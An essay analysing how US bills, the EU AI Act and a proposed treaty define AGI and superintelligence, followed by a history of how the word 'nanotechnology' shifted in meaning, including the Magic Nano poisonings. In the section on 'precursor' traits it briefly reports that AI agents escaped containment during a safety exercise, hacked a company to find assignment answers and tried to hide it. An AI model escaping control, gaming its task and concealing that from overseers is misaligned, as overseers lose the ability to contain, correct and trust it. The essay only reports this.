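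Senators and witnesses said much less about AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell valued the technology at $14 quadrillion or more "if we succeed". Leach added the words "in building AGI" to the quotation. Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. According to Leach, the participants never firmly defined even "AI".

Yet Blumenthal understood the warnings well enough. He knew that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but he said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. A clearer definition of "superhuman" would not obviously have changed his mind. Commercial use of "superintelligence" also cannot explain what senators did or failed to do in these hearings, because companies had barely begun to use the word as a brand; Meta named its laboratory only in 2025.

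Leach chose illustrative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up, so the analysis shows that senators held these assumptions but not how common they were. Leach also calls the participants overwhelmingly industry representatives, based on a count of ten out of sixteen, but ten would be just under half of the 21 who testified. Leach believes AI systems only copy patterns and never learn, and therefore treats most of the promised benefits as hype. Some of those promises were sound. For example, Senator Dick Durbin marvelled that AI could turn a napkin sketch of a website into working code, which is now routine.

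### How bills define the words

Bills to ban superintelligent AI now exist in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American definitions have changed quickly. In July 2025 a Senate bill, S. 2604, proposed a steering committee on AGI in the Defense Department (PolicySoup, *S. 2604 (119th) Bill Overview*). BillTrack50 summarises the bill's definition of AGI. Two months later Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a government programme to test advanced AI. The programme would help Congress work out whether AI systems could "reach artificial superintelligence", according to the text on Congress.wiki. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* paraphrases what that would involve.

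Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The definition in the announcement comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders's office. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports the definition in the introduced bill. For comparison, the table includes a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

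| Text | Term | What a system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | Potentially match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | Superintelligence | Work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control |
| Proposed treaty, 2025 | Superintelligence | Be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
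| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be able to disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Exceed human cognitive ability, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The phrase "match or exceed" defines AGI in one bill and superintelligence in another. Hawley and Blumenthal add autonomy and self-modification. The first test in the Sanders and Casar summary includes neither, and it refers to "a broad range" of tasks, which is a weaker requirement than "most". The summary also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This test sets a lower bar for superintelligence than OpenAI's Charter sets for AGI, because the Charter requires a system to outperform people, not just match them.

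OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day that Sanders and Casar published the summary. Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would have counted as superintelligence under the summary's definition. The bill introduced three weeks later required a system to exceed human ability, which partly restores the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. The bill does not specify how far a system must exceed human ability or which humans it should be compared with. Fletcher and Khan found the same gaps in company definitions of AGI.

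Gary Marcus told the subcommittee in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He still thinks so, and he sees arguments for a temporary pause, but he opposes this bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he calls its ban on superhuman AI research "too broad" and naive about how hard benchmarking is. He was responding to the September summary, but the later version has the same benchmarking problem, because somebody would still have to choose the tests for whether a system exceeds human ability.

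### The Statement on Superintelligence in a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and a Senate bill quoted it within six months. Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill, which proposes a halt to building AI data centres, on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the draft published by Sanders's office (2026), the findings, which explain why Congress should act, quote the call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They attribute it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders", and don't mention that Prince Harry and actors also signed it.

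The finding includes the conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but omits the definition of "superintelligence" in the statement's preamble. This did little harm, because the word only had to convey seriousness and findings do not oblige anyone to do anything. The drafters carefully defined what they wanted to restrict, an "artificial intelligence data center". When Sanders moved "superintelligence" into a criminal prohibition in September, he had to define it because a conviction could lead to prison.

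He also dropped the conditions for ending the ban. The statement's signatories asked for a ban that would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, but the Act's ban is permanent unless Congress repeals it.

### The "precursor" traits

The Act would apply well before anyone built superintelligence. It also covers "precursor" traits, meaning anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six of them, according to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026). The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people,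 and a system modifying its own functions.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, including for use inside the company that built it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this would outlaw AI already in use. He relies on the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether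 a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

A system needs only one of the traits to be illegal. A defender could reply that a press release is not the law, and that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which today's models don't do. But that reading clears them of only one trait, and the evidence on the others is hard to dismiss. Sanders's announcement cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. If that account is fair, the agents hacked and deceived, and Schlangen is right about the bill's reach.

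Neither sponsor seems to have answered the article directly. The closest thing to a reply came when Casar and Sanders unveiled the bill. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". The list would not cover a narrow diagnostic tool, but it would cover the general models that many medical products run on.

The better defence is that the sponsors mean to cover today's most advanced models. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. A ban that took effect only once a company had built a superintelligence might come too late. Similarly, nuclear treaties control fissile material because a rule against finished bombs would be much harder to enforce. This is a serious argument, but if the bill is meant to cover today's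 models, its title is a poor guide to its contents. Some voters who backed a pause and a ban in the Data for Progress poll may not have realised that the ban could reach a model they use at work.

The Act mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, only once and does not define it. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" to ban it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Act. A narrower bill would depend entirely on a definition that the Act lacks.

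### Two ways for a definition to become too wide

The findings of the data centre bill also quote the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In March 2023 no system on the market fitted that description. Today it covers products that people use to draft emails. The words still mean the same thing, and the phrase covers more systems only because the technology has improved.

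By contrast, the September summary of the Act applies "superintelligence" to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. That is far below Bostrom's standard of clear superiority in all practical and relevant domains, and it would have been too broad a use of the word even if AI had made no progress since 2014. Nothing shows that the sponsors took this lower standard from company marketing. Legislators who fear a technology have their own reason to set a low threshold, and the phrase "match or exceed" was already in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

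Most of the precursor traits have become broad because AI has advanced. The ability to hack through a computer's defences meant much the same in 2018 as it does now, and few people would have objected then to a ban on AI systems that could do it unaided. But if the bill's wording is as broad as Roll Call's summary, the trait of deceiving people was too broad from the start, because poker programs were already bluffing professional players in 2017.

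A drafter can fix a stretched term by restoring omitted qualifiers, such as "greatly" or "virtually all". When models now meet a definition, redrafting only postpones Congress's decision about whether to ban models that millions of people use. Schlangen and Sanders disagree completely about that decision, although they agree quite closely about what the models can do.

One clear advantage of statutory definitions over ordinary usage is that a company's label has no legal effect. Meta would not break the law by calling an agent that orders groceries "personal superintelligence", and a company could not escape the law by calling a dangerous system an "assistant". Prosecutors could still show a jury the advertising, and a company that had advertised a "cybersecurity superintelligence" would find it awkward to argue that the system cannot hack anything. That risk might make some marketing departments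 more careful.

### The other route: "general-purpose AI"

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses neither word in its operative definitions. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a test of breadth that involves no comparison to people. Providers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than a set amount of compute counts by default.

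This let the EU regulate products already on the market without settling whether AGI was near or even possible. A model falls under the Act whatever its maker calls it. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises as they improve and does not go out of date as "more powerful than GPT-4" did. But a standard that rises this way cannot mark the arrival of something new, so the leading model of 2024 and a model that could escape human control would be in the same legal category.

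The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about thirty countries, also took "general-purpose AI" as its subject. The interim edition of May 2024 had to explain that this is different from artificial general intelligence. The two terms and their usual abbreviations, GPAI and AGI, are so similar that a casual reader could easily conclude that Europe has already regulated AGI. That conclusion would be correct under some definitions of AGI, such as the one Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use.

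"General-purpose" also sounds harmless. It describes a model's breadth, so a specialised model that designed dangerous viruses could fall outside the term, while the American bill's weapons trait would cover that model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* translates the Act's term into "frontier models", the industry's name for the most advanced models, before explaining the duty to report incidents.

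Disputes over definitions arose even where the vocabulary was calmer. LawAI argues that the reporting duty depends on a single definition and that its scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI might also have preferred not to report, which a vague duty would make easier.

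American legislators have also tried avoiding the words. In its annual defence act, Congress created a Pentagon committee much like the one in S. 2604, but left "AGI" out of the name and called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a plan for voluntary standards on using AI agents safely. "Agent" is easier to recognise than "superintelligence", but voluntary standards would also restrict companies far less than a ban, which may be why the bill uses a more modest term.

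*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, warns that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives. This wording conveys the danger without technical terms, but it also introduces the idea of self-awareness, which a system does not need to be dangerous, as Gubrud pointed out in 1997.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies keep developing narrow tools and anything well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined "intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. Companies would therefore have to prove safety, whereas Sanders would have prosecutors prove superintelligence. Aguirre's wording depends much less on how "superintelligence" is defined, though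 someone would still have to measure autonomy.

### Why governments have done little

Cappelletti reports that Congress has done little to rein in AI companies, even as some of the industry's own leaders warn of catastrophe. One possible explanation is that inflated terms lead legislators to misunderstand the warnings. Legislators may also understand the warnings but not believe them, or believe them but give other goals priority. A strict definition of superintelligence would help legislators who are confused, but it would do little to persuade those who think superintelligence is impossible, and it might make those who want to build it first more determined.

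President Donald Trump's use of "superintelligence" is the best evidence of confusion. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. Used that way, the term applies to every AI system, so a listener learns nothing from it about how capable a system is. Trump and Sanders could discuss superintelligence without noticing that they meant different things.

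But Trump's policy doesn't seem to depend on this. He has rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Adopting Bostrom's definition would give him a stronger reason to want to win.

Some evidence of disbelief comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge. He told the news agency AFP that talk of super-AI provokes an "immune reaction" because "it sounds like science fiction", in a story on the difficulty of explaining these ideas to politicians and the public, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025). This is one person's impression, but he gave it in March 2025, three months before Meta named its laboratory, so product branding cannot have caused the reaction he described. Branding may even have weakened it, since a word that appears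 in company announcements sounds less like science fiction. All the American bills described above came after Meta's announcement, but so did better models and the Statement on Superintelligence, and either could explain why legislators took up the word.

Scepticism about AGI had expert support at the time. Barfield cites a survey by a leading association of AI researchers, in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, described the companies' warnings as a way to make everyone dependent on them. A legislator who accepted these views in 2025 understood the term AGI but was relying on a forecast that GPT-6 Astra has since made much harder to defend. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the sceptics by arguing that governments would plan for even a chance of another giant pandemic, and that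 AGI would be a bigger event. His argument does not depend on the optimists being right about dates.

The American record best fits a conflict of interests. Leach found that in 2023 senators and witnesses treated American leadership in AI as a national interest. In November 2025 a senator introduced a resolution, listed by The Lobby as *S.Res. 490* (2025), on ensuring that the United States "achieves and maintains artificial intelligence dominance". Casar said that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one. Marcus, who has no stake in the leading laboratories and plainly understands the terms, thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee "leaving the US behind". Sanders and Casar partly accept the point, since their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. The dispute is over whether China would stop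 too, and defining superintelligence will not settle it.

Sanders has blamed ignorance, saying when he announced the data centre bill that Congress was "way behind where it should be in understanding" AI, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. It suits him to say so, because it implies that colleagues who understood AI would agree with him. Blumenthal's record suggests otherwise. In 2023 he expected superhuman AI within a few years and thought a pause would never happen. By 2025 he was sponsoring a bill to test for superintelligence, a much weaker measure than a pause.

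## Nanotechnology: how the word changed and what happened to the risk debate

The word "nanotechnology" is the closest precedent for what is happening to "AGI" and "superintelligence", and its meaning has mostly finished changing. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized it as a name for machines that would build things atom by atom, which he thought could cure cancer or destroy life on Earth. Twenty years later companies were using it for sunscreen, tennis equipment and a bathroom spray. In the years between, scientists, lobbyists and members of Congress fought over what the word meant, and the outcome influenced which dangers officials discussed.

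### Machines that build atom by atom

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* centered on the "assembler", a molecule-sized machine that could put atoms together in almost any reasonable arrangement. One assembler would take far too long to make anything useful, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If each assembler makes one copy per round, thirty rounds turn one assembler into about a billion. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) describes Drexler's example of a rocket engine that assemblers grow in a vat in less than a day, with almost no human attention.

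The danger comes from the same arithmetic, because assemblers that escaped and kept copying themselves could use up everything living and leave a dead planet covered in what Drexler called "grey goo". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had included this scenario because he feared people would be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the risks. The book therefore introduced the word to the public along with a warning about the technology.

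### A rival definition by size

In 1974, before Drexler used the word, Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science suggested "nanotechnology" for engineering precise to about a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. A rival definition appeared within about a year of Drexler's book. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology projects and defined the field as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres.

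Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the two meanings in the United States from 1986 to 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists in 2006, so those accounts may contain some hindsight. Their other sources date from the period studied: 262 items in *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings, 327 news stories, and 52 issues of the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded to promote his technology and prepare people for it.

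Unlike Drexler's definition, which requires a machine that does a particular thing, the size definition mainly requires something to be small. An official from the National Science Foundation told Congress that photography was a "relatively old" kind of nanotechnology. Keiper replies that by that standard Renaissance painters were nanotechnologists too, because their glazes contained nanoparticles. The American government later settled on a range of 1 to 100 nanometres and added that "unique phenomena" at that scale should make new applications possible. Small size was therefore not supposed to be enough, but the condition about unique phenomena is easy to forget and hard to check. According to Keiper (2005), in *Molecular manufacturing back on the table*, Ari Requicha, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, thought the range was both too broad and too narrow, because it included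 thin films, which he did not consider nanotechnology, and excluded the placing of single atoms.

In the late 1980s the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology considered it science fiction. Many of the news stories in Granqvist and Laurila's sample from then through most of the 1990s were reviews of science fiction novels. But the word had a glamour that physics and chemistry lacked. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the budget for biomedical research was on its way to doubling in five years while money for physics, chemistry and engineering was stagnant, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about those subjects. A physicist told them that researchers who wanted a big funding programme had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler".

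Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, was the most prominent of these advocates. He said that Drexler had inspired him to enter the field, and he spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. In June 1999 he told a congressional hearing that "a golden new era" was about to begin, but in written testimony that year he called Drexler's version of nanotechnology "just a dream" and said the facts of nature would always prevent it.

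In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. His speech quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked in 1959 what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Its money went to almost anyone working at the nanoscale. By the 2016 fiscal year Congress had appropriated about $21.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option". He compared it to asking whether there would be breakthroughs in chemistry in the next decade. That breadth helps people raise money, but listeners learn very little from a promise that can't fail.

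In 2003 Drexler complained publicly that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term", because scientists were relabelling work they had done for decades. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*, an article on Military.com, quotes him alongside Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the field and agreed that scientists were dressing up their research. Drexler was less strict at other times. According to the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly*, when Intel began making chips with 65-nanometre features, he said that they qualified as nanotechnology and that he only wanted people to understand that the word had acquired a new use.

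### How the danger changed along with the word

Once nanotechnology was attracting funding, the word's frightening history became a problem for the scientists who had adopted it. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, published a report that drew on the same fears, and Prince Charles expressed concern. Scientists had recently seen European consumers reject genetically modified food and did not want them to reject nanotechnology too. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, said that researchers had to divorce themselves from the "lunatic fringe".

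Smalley argued on scientific grounds that assemblers could not work, because a machine could not place one atom without disturbing its neighbours. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the reaction space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already put molecules together precisely, so nothing in nature forbids it. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. The exchange did not settle the question. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children", which is a complaint about risk communication and has no bearing on whether assemblers can work.

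During 2003, "the risks of nanotechnology" came to refer mostly to toxicology in official discussion. Long-term dangers dominated a congressional hearing in April, where Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified. The chemist Vicki Colvin raised the question of whether particles such as carbon nanotubes harm health and the environment. No futurists were present at a big workshop on social implications in December. Its report dealt with nanomaterials, social inequality and education, and largely dismissed the dangers that Joy and Drexler had described.

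That was a defensible choice, since nanoparticles were already on sale and assemblers did not exist. Drexler wrote in 2004 that grey goo was "an obsolete distraction". By then he called his version of the technology molecular manufacturing, and he thought factories that do not copy themselves would be a simpler way to do it, so nobody would have a reason to build anything like a runaway replicator. He still worried about deliberate uses of such factories, such as making powerful weapons. Officials who had dismissed grey goo rarely considered that danger separately.

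Drexler blamed two things for this. The first was his own term "grey goo", which he wished he had made less catchy, because the image of swarming nanobugs had taken over public perceptions. The second was the spread of the word "nanotechnology" to almost unrelated fields, whose members then tried to escape the association with grey goo by denying that the original machines were possible. Drexler had a stake in this account, and Granqvist and Laurila's chronology supports it only in part. The attacks on his ideas did multiply after Joy's essay, but Smalley had already called the machines a fantasy in 1999.

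If Drexler is right, a stretched term can do harm besides making listeners credulous or sceptical. People who borrow a frightening word for harmless work then have a reason to deny that what the word used to name is possible or dangerous. Their denial is persuasive because they are experts, even if only in a neighbouring subject.

Even the people who had raised the alarm changed their message. In January 2004 Peterson told readers of the Foresight newsletter to expect more emphasis on beneficial uses, and she and Drexler both said that the institute had to play down self-replication to be taken seriously. In 2005 the institute adopted a new mission, ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology". Granqvist and Laurila nevertheless conclude that Drexler's meaning persisted among the wider public, because novels and news stories had spread it widely. They base this on what the media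 printed and did not survey anyone, but their evidence suggests that officials can adopt a new meaning well before the public does.

### The study that Congress asked for

In 2003 Congress passed a law to continue the nanotechnology programme. An early version of the bill would have ordered a study to develop, as far as possible, a consensus on "whether molecular manufacturing is technically feasible", with a timeframe and a research agenda. The final law instead required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to determine the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly".

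Self-assembly happens when molecules arrange themselves without anyone placing them. In the broadest sense, water does it when it freezes. Chemists were already using it to make membranes and medical sensors when Congress ordered a study of whether it was possible. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied Drexler's version of the technology, wrote that the substitute name was "similar enough to fool people" (quoted in Nanotechnology Now). Nobody seems to have shown that it fooled any legislator.

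At first Tim Harper and Paul Holister, of the consultancy Cientifica, assumed that a drafter who didn't understand the subject had made a mistake. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed, writing in NanoBot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) that people who understood nanotechnology had checked the text very carefully and that the change was political. Cientifica later agreed with him, according to the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*.

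According to The New Atlantis, the journal where Keiper was managing editor, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, told a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea of a "devious cabal". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither the scientific community nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". His remarks don't contradict the official's admission, because a trade association can lobby against a study without being part of a conspiracy. But the admission shows only that the Alliance asked, and McCain's office may have had its own reasons for removing the study.

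The same section of the law also orders a study on responsible development, whose listed topics include "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into natural environments. This weakens the idea that someone set out to remove Drexler's subject altogether. Congress asked for advice on managing the danger Drexler had described, but not on whether the machines that would cause it could exist.

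### The 2006 review

The National Research Council's committee did not accept the narrow question. At its workshop in February 2005, two government officials urged it to focus on a few subjects and avoid more speculative ones. Alan Goldstein, a committee member, answered that if the committee did not look into molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!"

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) dealt with self-assembly in a few paragraphs, finding it feasible for both materials and devices. It then turned to a broader question, whether people could build systems that manufacture complex objects with molecular precision, and explained why self-assembly alone would not be enough. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If, for illustration, one part in 10,000 goes into the wrong place, a structure of 55 parts, about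 the number of proteins in a bacterial ribosome, comes out perfect more than 99% of the time. A structure of 100,000 parts does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

The National Academies committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to shaping matter at the scale of single atoms, though it described a large gap between what had been done in laboratories and the cheap manufacture of computers or buildings. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reports the committee's conclusion that the reliability of such manufacturing systems was very hard to predict and that experiments were the right way to find out. Drexler thought the committee's report fairly favourable, and it did not support Smalley's claim that the laws of nature made such systems impossible.

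The substituted wording therefore did less damage than its critics had feared. Officials can narrow a question by choosing a term, but the experts they appoint may know what the question was meant to be and answer that one instead. This protection depended on the committee, because one that wanted to avoid controversy could have answered the question as written.

It is less clear that anyone acted on the answer. Keiper wrote in 2009 that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the council had recommended. The wording of the 2003 law can hardly explain this, because the agencies had since received the committee's advice in plain terms. They may have thought the idea unpromising or not wanted to be associated with it.

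### Did anyone hijack the word?

Richard Jones, author of the nanotechnology book *Soft Machines*, replied to Keiper's anniversary post in the comments of The New Atlantis. He objected to what he called a "futurists' fable", which he thought misleading at almost every point. In this story, Feynman had the vision, Drexler named and popularised it, the government launched its programme to pursue it, and then chemists and materials scientists hijacked the programme for unrelated work.

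Jones argued that Feynman's lecture was a loose collection of ideas about control on a small scale, and that some of them had already changed the world without any assemblers. Writing on a very small scale underlies modern computing, and layers of atomic thickness make white LEDs work. Drexler's contribution was more original than the story suggests, because he was inspired by the machinery of living cells. But Jones wrote that this machinery works on different principles from cogs and gears, since physics in water at the nanoscale is unlike the physics of everyday objects. This is a better objection than Smalley's objection about fingers, because it explains how a ribosome can work when a tiny factory might not. Jones also estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the quarrel over the word was irrelevant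 in countries such as China, Korea and Japan.

Jones is right that chemists did not take over a word with a settled meaning. Taniguchi had used it for precision engineering before Drexler, and the British size definition is arguably closer to Taniguchi's meaning than assemblers are. By the fixed-definition test, "nanotechnology" looks inflated if the baseline is *Engines of Creation* and merely broadened if the baseline is Taniguchi's 1974 usage. Jones's argument is weaker against the complaint about connotation. Granqvist and Laurila's interviews show that some scientists deliberately used futuristic rhetoric to win funding for work that did not need assemblers. They had a legitimate claim to the word, but much of the excitement attached to it came from Drexler.

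It is harder to establish whether legislators misunderstood what they were paying for. The New Atlantis argues that they had Drexler's machines in mind, and quotes Representative Michael Burgess on moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". One enthusiastic speech does not show what Congress believed, and the lobbyist's account of balancing the science budget offers a simpler explanation for the votes.

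### What firms did with the label

Companies stretched even the broad definition. In 2007 Jennifer Woolley examined 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories and found that only 298, about 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. *Hedging your bets*, a study by Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley of how executives used the word, reports the figure. The other 82% may not all have made false claims, since the compilers may have listed some firms that never asked to appear. Companies could easily get away with using the word loosely because it takes an expert to tell whether a firm really uses nanotechnology.

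Granqvist and colleagues found that executives followed one of three strategies with the nanotechnology label. Some claimed it, some distanced their firms from it, and many hedged by using it on some occasions and disowning it on others. A firm's capabilities did not explain the choice, since some executives whose firms lacked the technology claimed the label and some whose firms had the technology avoided it. The choice depended more on how ambiguous executives found the word, what they thought it would signal, and whether they feared the firm could not deliver what the label promised.

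Cheap talk would explain the executives who claimed the label without the capability. Those who had the capability but disowned the label create a different problem. In the illustrative calculation about dangerous systems, loose use alone cut the likelihood ratio from 90 to 3. If companies that have the capability also use the term less often, 50% of the time instead of 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.7. A listener would then learn little from hearing the label and could not take its absence as reassurance.

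A label can also harm the firms that use it. Granqvist and colleagues recall that investors in the late 1990s treated firms with ".com" in their names as members of an exciting new industry, and that the same suffix hurt firms after the crash. A company that hedges its use of a label can drop it quickly if it becomes a liability. Hedging helps the company, but it leaves the public with a word that means one thing in a funding application and another in a safety form.

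### Magic Nano

In late March 2006, German discount shops began selling two sprays called Magic Nano, which were supposed to leave a water-repellent coating on glass and ceramic. On 27 March a poison centre received a report that someone had fallen ill after using one. Over the next few days dozens of people had coughing fits and trouble breathing, and a few developed fluid in the lungs. The distributor recalled the products within a day of the authorities intervening.

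The first warning, *Exercise caution when using "nano-sealing sprays" containing a propellant* (2006), came from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and described the products as sprays with water-repellent nanoparticles. Two weeks later, BfR's *Cause of intoxications with nano spray not yet fully elucidated* (2006) still referred to nanoparticles as a component of the aerosol and said nobody knew whether they had contributed to the poisonings. The distributors could not supply the full recipe because their own suppliers had not told them.

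On 6 April the ETC Group renewed its call for a global moratorium on laboratory research in nanotechnology and for a recall of consumer products containing engineered nanoparticles. Its *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006) reported the industry's reply that the spray might contain no nanoparticles and that the maker could simply be exploiting the word. The group's director, Pat Mooney, admitted that nobody knew whether nanotechnology was to blame, and argued that nobody could know because there were no labelling rules or agreed definitions. According to InternetNews' *Nano Spray Recall Raises Potential Health Risks*, Andrew Maynard, an expert on airborne particles, was also unsure whether the product contained nanoparticles or just formed a thin layer.

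On 26 May, after a meeting with the companies and tests by two laboratories, BfR announced that the sprays contained no nanoparticles. The institute's *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (2006) explains that "nano" in the name referred to the thin film left on the surface. A film measured in nanometres could arguably count as nanotechnology under the official size range, which is why Requicha thought that range too broad. These sprays left hardly any film, because most of the active ingredients had disappeared during production and the cans contained little more than solvents. According to *Where's the magic gone?*, a post on the chemistry blog The Sceptical Chymist, the manufacturers said that without the recall customers would have complained that the product didn't work.

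Reports of the incident give very different numbers of victims.

| Date | Who counted | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2006 | BfR | 39, six with fluid in the lungs |
| 6 April 2006 | ETC Group | At least 77 |
| 12 April 2006 | BfR | 97 |
| 26 May 2006 | BfR | More than 110 |
| 2007 | BfR | 150, eight with fluid in the lungs |

These figures all refer to the same outbreak. They rose mainly because reports from doctors and poison centres took time to reach BfR. BfR's *Cases of poisoning reported by physicians 2006* (2007) shows that the poison centres had already recorded 69 cases by about 29 March, two days before BfR announced 39. The figure of 150 is the most complete, although BfR was still evaluating those reports when it published the figure.

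The likely cause was the aerosol can, whose propellant breaks liquid into droplets of about 10 micrometres, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. A pump makes droplets of more than 100 micrometres, which are too large to do so, and the same liquid had been sold in pump bottles for years without any reported harm. Ordinary waterproofing sprays had caused similar outbreaks in Germany in the early 1980s and in the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2002. The name on the can did not keep BfR's experts from suspecting the droplets early on, but it made injuries from an old and fairly well understood hazard look like the first caused by a new technology.

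Some later publications missed the correction. On 15 June, nearly three weeks after BfR's announcement, *Nanoparticle safety under scanner* (Awasthi, 2006) reported that the product contained silicate nanoparticles and had made about 90 people ill. A 2013 medical paper, *Inhalation Toxicity of Humidifier Disinfectants as a Risk Factor*, still linked the case to nanoparticles.

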